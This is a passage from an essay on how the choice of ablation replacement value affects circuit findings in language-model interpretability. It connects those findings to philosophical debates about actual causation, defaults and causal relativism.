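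Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole heads. Scores rose when they ablated individual connections. In the version that best matched the discoverers' hypothesis, the median score was well over 100 per cent, which means that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Mean ablation was itself ambiguous, because the score rose steadily with the number of sentences averaged.

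In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit, so it is hard to say which of these scores is misleading. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied a tiny transformer that the program Tracr had compiled from known code. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, but the model fails when zero ablation destroys the information.

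Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods based on resampling against the circuit that zero ablation requires, which they treated as the correct one, and all three seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues instead compared them with the circuit that resampling requires, and made all three search over connections, each recovered it perfectly. Noise can't explain the disagreement between the two circuits, because the code is known and each circuit is correct in some respect. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. The connection belongs in the circuit if working out the position counts as part of the task, but not if we take the position as given.

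The replacement value also affects how close circuits found by hand come to the best possible result. Li and Janson compared two such circuits in GPT-2 small with circuits that they found by automatic search. With the optimised constant, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29 per cent lower than the hand-made one for indirect object identification, and 42 per cent lower for completing a sentence with a later year. With the other replacements, even circuits smaller than the hand-made ones had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower on the first task and 70 to 84 per cent lower on the second.

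### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies find that the choice of replacement value makes little difference to their conclusions. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with between two and four billion parameters. They ablated each circuit with zero and then with the mean, and measured the drop in accuracy on every task. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the two sets of results correlated at 0.97. Their main finding about these circuits, that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit, also held with both values. With one of their two search methods, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with zero and 1.6 with the mean. For circuits made of individual neurons, the corresponding difference was much larger with both values, at 29.4 points with zero and 36.1 with the mean.

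*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the five heads that mattered most for a set of school maths problems reduced performance on those problems by 40.6 when the replacement value was zero and by 36.3 when it was the mean. The standard deviations were about 6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ablating five random heads reduced performance by about 6.

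These studies compare zero with the mean as replacement values for components that the researchers had already selected, and they measure large drops in accuracy. Méloux and colleagues have some evidence on whether the choice of value affects which components researchers select. They searched for circuits in a small Llama model on the task of completing a sentence with a later year. They found a circuit of 28 connections when they used the mean as the replacement value, and one of 16 when they used values from matched inputs. The overlap, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number in either circuit, was 0.571. This equals 16 divided by 28, so the smaller circuit must lie wholly inside the larger one. The two circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 20 and 19 per cent of inputs respectively.

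Using a mean taken separately at each position in the sentence made a bigger difference. It gave a circuit of 33 connections, only 14 of which were among the original 28, and this circuit disagreed with the full model on 41 per cent of inputs. Méloux and colleagues also report an overlap of 0.086, but in that comparison they changed both the replacement value and how they combined scores across inputs. Drawing a new sample of sentences, with no change in method, reduced the average overlap between circuits to 0.561 across their models and tasks, so much of the variation has nothing to do with the replacement value. They recommend varying the intervention and reporting how the circuit changes.

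Small effects are more fragile. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models use different circuits for common and rare words. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Some connections appeared only in circuits for words of a certain frequency. The researchers added these connections to the core that all the circuits shared, and measured how much they improved accuracy on words of that frequency and on other words.

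With resampling, the connections helped slightly more with words of their own frequency. The advantage was between 0.016 and 0.029, where 1 is perfect accuracy, and was statistically significant in all five models. With zero as the replacement value, it was at most 0.012, and with the mean, it wasn't significant in any model. Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage is probably a product of resampling.

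Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, leaving little room for any advantage to show. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models was between 0.048 and 0.069, larger than with resampling but too variable to be statistically significant. So the experiment leaves open whether the advantage is real. Their broader claim that the circuits do much the same thing is better supported, because with resampling the connections helped with other words at least 81 per cent as much as with their own.

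Researchers who choose resampling must still decide which other input to take the replacement values from. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) tested circuits that let a model learn a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. It first took resampled values from the next prompt in the list and calculated means over prompts with many different pairs of labels. When it switched to prompts of the same kind with the same labels, one result reversed. The score for a Qwen model's circuit working alone on arbitrary symbols fell from +0.49 to −0.28, while the scores for two other models rose.

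The same study explains why resampling can be harsher than using the mean. Half the time, the other prompt has the opposite answer, so any head outside the circuit that carries evidence about the answer now supplies evidence for the wrong one, whereas the mean only removes the evidence. Resampling lowered the circuit's score by 0.5 to 0.9 more than the mean did, in units of log-probability, when the labels were ordinary words, but not when they were arbitrary symbols. This suggests that many heads outside the circuit help to produce ordinary words, but not arbitrary symbols. The disagreement between the two replacement values therefore showed that the circuit for words was incomplete.

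### When several explanations fit

Even if different ablations agreed, the explanation might not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits inside it reproduced its behaviour without error, and each could be read as more than one arrangement of logic gates.

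They also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that implemented it. They tried two algorithms for XOR. Both matched the network perfectly under interventions on their intermediate steps, and each did so in several places in the network. The search was complete and the results did not depend on chance, so more data would not have narrowed the choice.

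Something similar happens in larger models, although nobody can check every circuit in them. When Makou and colleagues repeated their search three times on words of the same frequency, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections in the largest Pythia model appeared in all three circuits. Yet across their models, when a circuit from one search was run on the test data from another, its accuracy was between 99.0 and 101.7 per cent of the original. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most of the circuits share.

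This gives a more stable circuit, but the connections it leaves out may still have had an effect. A connection that only one search selects could be irrelevant, or one of several that have the same effect, any of which the search might have kept. Counting how often a connection appears can't rule out the second possibility, which is the problem of the two rocks again.

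## In what sense causal claims, and ablation claims, are objective

Two researchers can ablate the same attention head with different replacement values and report different effects, and neither need have made a mistake. Two people can also agree on every fact about the king's coffee and still disagree about whether the antidote saved him. Cases like these lead some writers to call causation partly subjective. But a causal claim can be objective in at least four senses:

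- *Independence from attitudes.* The claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks, wants or values.
- *Invariance.* Every apt model of the situation gives the same verdict.
- *Agreement.* Competent inquirers with the same evidence reach the same answer.
- *Determinacy given a contrast.* The claim is true or false once we state the alternative we have in mind.

A claim can be objective in one sense and not in another. A cup on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the platform. It has no speed until we choose what to measure against, but once we choose, its speed doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Chess players all agree that bishops move diagonally, although this is true only because people adopted the rule. There is a fact about what a particular dinosaur ate on a particular day, although inquirers may never agree on it.

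### Where attitudes enter

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that actual causation is partly subjective, and contrast their view with the common picture of the philosopher as a chemist analysing the structure of a molecule. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, and in principle we can check them by intervening. But no set of variables is uniquely correct. After a serious traffic accident, for example, an engineer may blame the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up.

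These answers don't conflict, because the accident could have depended on all four. Billy's late rock is a harder case, since his throw is a cause in the three-variable model but not in the larger one. But the freedom to choose variables doesn't by itself make causation subjective. McDonald points out in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that most theories count something as a cause if at least one apt model does. On these theories, whether something is a cause doesn't depend on which model we use, and it depends on our attitudes only if they help determine which models are apt.

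Invariance doesn't guarantee independence from attitudes either. Gallow designed his theory so that removing inessential variables doesn't change its verdicts, but his models also specify which values are default. If a default came from a departmental rule, the verdict would depend on that rule even if it were the same in every model.

In his work with Halpern and with Knobe, Hitchcock lets norms affect the verdict on what caused what, but not the pattern of dependence. People can agree on such a verdict because they can look up the relevant norm, such as the department's rule about pens. But Bebb and Beebee observe in *Causal selection and egalitarianism* that the verdict depends on human interests, since people would have judged much the same events differently under a different rule.

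Statistical frequencies are real and don't depend on what anyone values, but which frequency counts as normal depends on who is asking. Bebb and Beebee discuss a forest fire on Earth that scientists on Venus watch through a telescope. Lightning is common on Venus and oxygen is rare, so the Venusians would supposedly name oxygen as the cause, while forest rangers on Earth would name the lightning. Stating the comparison, for example "abnormal for Earth", makes the claim determinate again.

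Hall allows context to shift defaults, but only within limits. We have little choice about the default for a neuron that stays silent unless something stimulates it. We have more choice about the rock in the sealed room, because we can replace it with either empty space or air. McDonald lists Hall among the writers who are willing to give up realism about actual causation, a description that fits the sealed room case better than the neuron case.

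Blanchard and Schaffer want causation itself to be free of norms, and they treat the influence of norms on our causal judgements as a bias. This suits what Bebb and Beebee call an egalitarian concept of causation, under which everything the effect depends on is equally a cause. Lewis had such a concept in mind when he dismissed our habit of singling out a few causes as "invidious discrimination". An egalitarian concept also has practical uses. For example, a court may need to know what harm someone's negligence did before it can decide whether that person is culpable.

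An egalitarian concept also seems to count the Queen's failure to water a stranger's plants as a cause of the plants' death. Blanchard and Schaffer's rule about serious possibilities avoids this, but it makes causal verdicts depend on attitudes again. Fischer imagines someone who believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's. Under the rule, this person would include the Queen in the model and leave the gardener out, so the bias would distort the model as well as the verdict. McDonald adds that neither likelihood nor normality, the obvious tests of seriousness, has a single measure that holds in every context.

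### Causation relative to a space of possibilities

McDonald's own solution is to add a third term to the causal relation. Besides a cause and an effect, a causal claim involves a *modal profile*, a set of ways the situation could have gone. We get a modal profile by holding some facts fixed and letting others vary.

The argument begins with what makes a model accurate. The right choice of variables depends on what could have happened, as the example of the train and its two tracks showed. Suppose a switch lights one lamp when it is up and another when it is down, and there is only enough copper wire to complete one circuit at a time. We need one variable for the lamps if we hold the amount of wire fixed, and two if there could have been more wire.

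The truth of a counterfactual can also depend on the profile. Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Let X = 1 if the chip is red and Y = 1 if Alice pecks, with Y = X. This equation implies that Alice would peck if the chip were red. That is true if the chip could only have been one of the factory's colours, because the only red among them is scarlet, but false if it could have been any colour, because it could have been crimson.

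This is a problem for the rule that one apt model is enough. The model of Alice is accurate relative to the factory's colours, so the chip's being red counts as a cause of the peck, although red seems too general. In another of McDonald's examples, the Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is unlocked and biscuits are available only from 12:00 to 12:15, and the tearoom is at least twenty minutes away, so the Prince either waters the plant or eats biscuits. A model with those two alternatives is accurate, and it implies that eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt. If the biscuits also gave him a stomach ache, a similar model implies that not watering the plant caused the stomach ache.

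McDonald gives two reasons why a model that includes every possibility would not avoid these verdicts. The first is an example from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger, in which a cylinder of gas has a plunger that can be locked at one of three heights or left free. When the plunger is locked, its height determines the volume of the gas, which affects the pressure. When it is free, the weight on top determines the pressure, which affects the volume and so the plunger's height. Unlocking the plunger therefore changes which variables depend on which, and no single model of the usual kind can represent both arrangements. This reason is limited because it relies on the ban on cycles. We could write equations that change form when the plunger is unlocked, but volume and pressure would then each appear in the other's equation, which creates a cycle.

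The second reason applies whatever formalism we use. Consider a car parked near Seattle in May 1932. The car could instead have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan in 2019 and exploded, killing the first person infected with COVID-19 before the virus spread. This is extremely unlikely but physically possible. If every physical possibility counts, the fact that the car was parked was a direct cause of the pandemic. Almost any earlier event would be a direct cause of almost any later one that it could have influenced. So we have to leave some possibilities out, and the situation doesn't determine which.

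McDonald concludes that nothing is a cause absolutely, only relative to what is taken as given. The Prince's eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt given the lock and the layout of the palace, but not given that he could have both eaten the biscuits and watered the plant. These claims are compatible, just as a cup on a moving train can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that the same problem affects any theory that reduces actual causation to counterfactuals or general causal tendencies, whether or not it uses causal models.

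McDonald describes this as keeping realism (independence from minds and language) and giving up objectivity (the existence of a single correct causal structure). In the terms used here, causal claims are independent of attitudes and determinate once we state the profile, but they are not invariant. Our interests influence which profile we choose. We usually prefer causal relations that hold in many everyday settings, because we can rely on them without keeping track of unusual facts such as the greenhouse lock. McDonald also explains the effect of norms on causal judgements as a preference for some profiles over others.

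Relativism doesn't solve the isomorphism problem. If we hold fixed that nobody poisons the coffee, the antidote is not a cause. Likewise, if we hold Suzy's throw fixed, Billy's throw is not a cause. If we let everything vary, the antidote and Billy's throw are both causes in the three-variable models under Halpern and Pearl's definition. Each profile for one story has a match in the other, so McDonald still needs Evident Mediation to distinguish the stories. One could say that we naturally treat poisoning as impossible and Suzy's staying still as possible, but that preference would function as a default.

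This relativity also creates a problem for ordinary disagreement. If one person says that the biscuits made the plant wilt and another denies it, both may be right relative to the profiles they have in mind. That is a good result if they were talking past each other. But they may instead be arguing about which possibilities matter, perhaps because they want to decide whether to blame the Prince or change the lock. Stating the profiles would then clarify their disagreement but not resolve it.

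### Fischer's argument from disagreement

Fischer agrees with Blanchard and Schaffer in rejecting defaults as a solution to the isomorphism problem. He defends defaults instead as a way to represent disagreement between people who accept the same causal model. Halpern and Hitchcock had introduced this problem with the example of the homeowner's flowers.

The argument is weak as a description of how people think. Someone who is sure that omissions are never causes may consider it irrelevant that the neighbour could have watered the flowers, and leave that possibility out of their model. Their model then differs from that of someone who includes it, so the two people don't disagree over a shared model.

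Fischer therefore makes a claim about how people *should* represent their disagreement. Suppose one person's model omits a variable X that another person considers a cause of Y. The omission could be a factual claim that changing X would make no difference to Y, or a normative judgement that changing X would make a difference but is too abnormal to consider. If both people have to include X and record its default separately, we can tell which the first person meant.

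Fischer's example is a dispute over rescue ships in the central Mediterranean. Frontex, the European border agency, reported that more migrants died there in 2016 despite more rescue efforts. It argued that ships near the Libyan coast encouraged people to attempt the crossing and allowed smugglers to use more dangerous boats. Fischer represents this with three variables: the presence of rescue ships (S), the number and riskiness of crossings (C), and deaths (D). More ships increase C, which increases D, but they also reduce D directly by saving people. Deaths rise overall if the first effect is larger than the second.

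Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, disputed the link from S to C. It attributed the greater danger to other factors, including the supply of seaworthy boats and the actions of Libyan militias and the Libyan coast guard. It also described the charities' ships as replacing state rescue missions that European governments had cut back at the end of 2014. Fischer reads this as treating the presence of rescue ships as the default.

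We can test the argument by applying Halpern and Hitchcock's definition to the sentence "the ships did not cause the rise in deaths". Suppose Frontex is right about what depends on what. If having rescue ships is the default, a world without them is less normal than the actual world, so the definition excludes it as a witness and the ships are not a cause. If having no ships is the default, they are a cause. Now suppose the ships don't affect C. Then they can only reduce deaths, so they are not a cause of the rise whatever the default. The sentence can therefore be true for a normative reason or a factual one, and a model with defaults shows which.

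But the example supports shared variables more than it supports defaults. Fischer himself says Forensic Oceanography's criticism is most naturally read as an attack on Frontex's causal model. Frontex compared 2015 with 2016, and the comparison shows the effect of the ships only if nothing else that mattered had changed. A larger model exposes this assumption without any defaults.

The two sides could also keep their norms out of the causal verdict. They could first settle whether deaths depended on the ships, and then argue about whether the ships should have been there. "Cause" would mean the same thing to both, and the factual and normative disagreements would still be separate. So Fischer has a good argument for recording norms explicitly, and against removing variables on the grounds that we don't take a possibility seriously, but he doesn't show that norms help determine what caused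 what.

McDonald's lamp example also shows a limit of the method. Someone who holds the amount of wire fixed needs one variable for the lamps, while someone who doesn't needs two. They have to agree on a space of possibilities before they can share a model.

### Four kinds of ablation claim

Claims from ablation studies vary in strength, and checking the stronger ones requires more information. The table shows whether four common claims are objective in each sense of the word.

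| Claim | Independent of attitudes? | Same in every apt model? | Would competent inquirers agree? | Determinate given a contrast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activation a with b changes the output by d | Yes | Yes, if we translate a and b | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes, the claim states the contrast |
| The effect appears under every replacement value tried | Yes | Yes, if we translate every value | Yes about the results, perhaps not about whether the list is long enough | Yes, given the list |
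| This component is necessary | Yes, once we fix the task and the test | Only if the models allow corresponding interventions | Only if they use the same standard | Only with a threshold and a range of replacements |
| This component caused the output | Disputed | Not in general | Often not | Only with a recipe, and perhaps a default |

An ablation claim has the form "replacing a with b changes the output by d." Recoding the component doesn't change d, as long as we recode a and b too. The researcher chooses b, but the choice is part of the claim, just as "relative to the platform" is part of a claim about speed. To make the claim checkable, researchers have to report the model's exact weights, the input, the component and its position in the text, the value of b, and how they measured the output. They also have to report whether later components could respond to the change or stayed at their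 original activations and, if b is a mean, which inputs it came from.

*The effect appears under every replacement value tried.* This combines several claims of the previous kind, so it is just as objective, but it doesn't cover untried values. In the four-colour automaton, someone who replaced red with only green and yellow could truthfully make this claim without learning that replacing it with blue has no effect. The effect also can't appear under every possible value, because replacing an activation with itself changes nothing. A stronger claim therefore has to specify a range, such as every activation that occurs on a given set of inputs. The values tried should also differ enough to provide separate evidence. If a model's mean activations are almost zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are nearly the same test.

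The claim that a component is necessary could mean that the output fails under one replacement, under most replacements or under all of them. We can test a version of the strongest reading with Li and Janson's optimised constant. No replacement that is independent of the input has a lower expected loss than this constant, so if the loss is unacceptable with it, the loss must also be unacceptable on average with zero, the mean or random resampling. This holds only if the search found the best constant, and it applies to the average loss, not to the loss on any single input.

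A component can also perform a function without being necessary for it, as when a backup head takes over after an ablation. Researchers therefore have to say whether they allowed backups to respond. They should also distinguish between what is necessary for this trained network and what is necessary for the task, since another network might do the task without any such component.

The claim that a component caused the output is a claim of actual causation, so the disputes about recipes and defaults apply to it. The redundant contributor and the unused safeguard from the last section have matching equations and values. Halpern and Pearl's recipe counts both as causes in the smaller models, while a theory with defaults may count only the contributor. The replacement value alone doesn't settle whether a component is a cause, so the researcher also has to state the recipe, the variables in the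 model and any defaults.

Given McDonald's relativism, a researcher should also say whether the alternatives include states that no input produces. Suppose two units, u and v, turn on for exactly the same inputs, but only u sends a signal to the output. If the profile of possibilities includes only states that some input could produce, v is never off unless u is off too. Relative to that profile, v's being on counts as a cause of the output, just as the Prince's biscuits count as a cause of the plant's wilting. An ablation can turn off v alone, and the output then stays the same. The ablation gives the more useful answer here, but it relies on a state that no input produces.

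### What intermediate variables can replace

In a causal theory, a default can supply the alternative to the actual state, and it can restrict which witnesses count. A richer set of intermediate variables can sometimes restrict the witnesses instead, but it can never supply the alternative. For example, recording the cancelling unit separated the safeguard from the contributor without any default. But recording more activations doesn't determine whether we should replace an activation with zero or with its mean.

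Intermediate variables can't always distinguish a safeguard network from a contributor network either, because the safeguard network may have no cancelling unit to record. Rewriting its equation, y = max(m, w), as m + w(1 − m) and treating w(1 − m) as a new variable doesn't help. We could do the same for the contributor network by rewriting max(u, v) as u + v(1 − u), and the two networks would match again. The same problem arises with "only Billy's rock hits the window".

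We could block this move by allowing only quantities that the network actually computes. This rule is stricter and clearer than "essential structure", because anyone can inspect the program. However, two programs can compute the same function through different steps. For example, engineers can sometimes multiply two weight matrices together in advance, which removes an intermediate result without changing the output. The rule therefore gives a determinate answer for each program, but it can give different answers for two programs that behave identically.

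Cases like Hall's figure 12 are harder still, because adding a variable did not remove the unwanted witness. The same problem would arise with a component that writes a misleading signal and also triggers a second component to erase it. To avoid counting the first component as a cause of the correct output, we would need a default or a different recipe. Halpern's result about alternating verdicts is another reason for caution.

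### Should there be a privileged baseline?

A baseline is the replacement value against which researchers measure a component's effect. The best argument for privileging one baseline over others is that some components have a resting state. How threshold units and sparse autoencoder features work makes zero their baseline, much as silence is the default for Hall's neurons.

A researcher's question can also determine the baseline. An engineer who wants to shrink a model by deleting an attention head should set the head's output to zero, while someone who wants to know how the head's contribution differs from usual should set it to its mean. The researcher chooses the purpose, but whether a baseline suits that purpose is an objective matter.

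A fixed baseline also makes studies easier to compare and harder to manipulate. If researchers can choose the replacement value after seeing the results, they can pick the one that makes a component look important. Blanchard and Schaffer make this complaint about free parameters, and choosing the baseline in advance answers it. Typical values are also informative about the conditions in which the network will be used. McDonald thinks this is also why we prefer causal relations that hold in everyday settings.

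But attention heads and many other components have no obvious resting state. If zero is special for them only because of how the model stores information, they may be more like the cells in the four-colour automaton, for which any choice of default would be arbitrary.

Using the mean as a baseline raises the same problem as the Venusians' forest fire example. A head may have one average activation over ordinary English text and another over the prompts for a particular task. Both averages are facts about the network, but which one counts as the normal activation depends on the set of inputs someone chooses. Fixing that choice in advance prevents manipulation, but it doesn't make the choice correct, since a whole field could agree on a poor baseline.

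A single baseline also hides differences between components. Suppose one component adds its activation to the output, while another adds 4 whenever its activation is at least 2. Both activations are currently 4. Replacing either with zero lowers the output by 4, so the components look equally important. Replacing the first activation with 3 lowers the output by 1, while replacing the second with 3 doesn't change it.

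These objections rule out a universal baseline, but not one justified by a component's mechanism or by a particular question. A threshold unit can have zero as its baseline even if the attention head next to it has no baseline. The engineer who plans to delete that head can still use zero for it. If neither the mechanism nor the question picks out a value, researchers can report how the output changes across a stated range of replacement values. Readers can then find the effect for whichever contrast they need.
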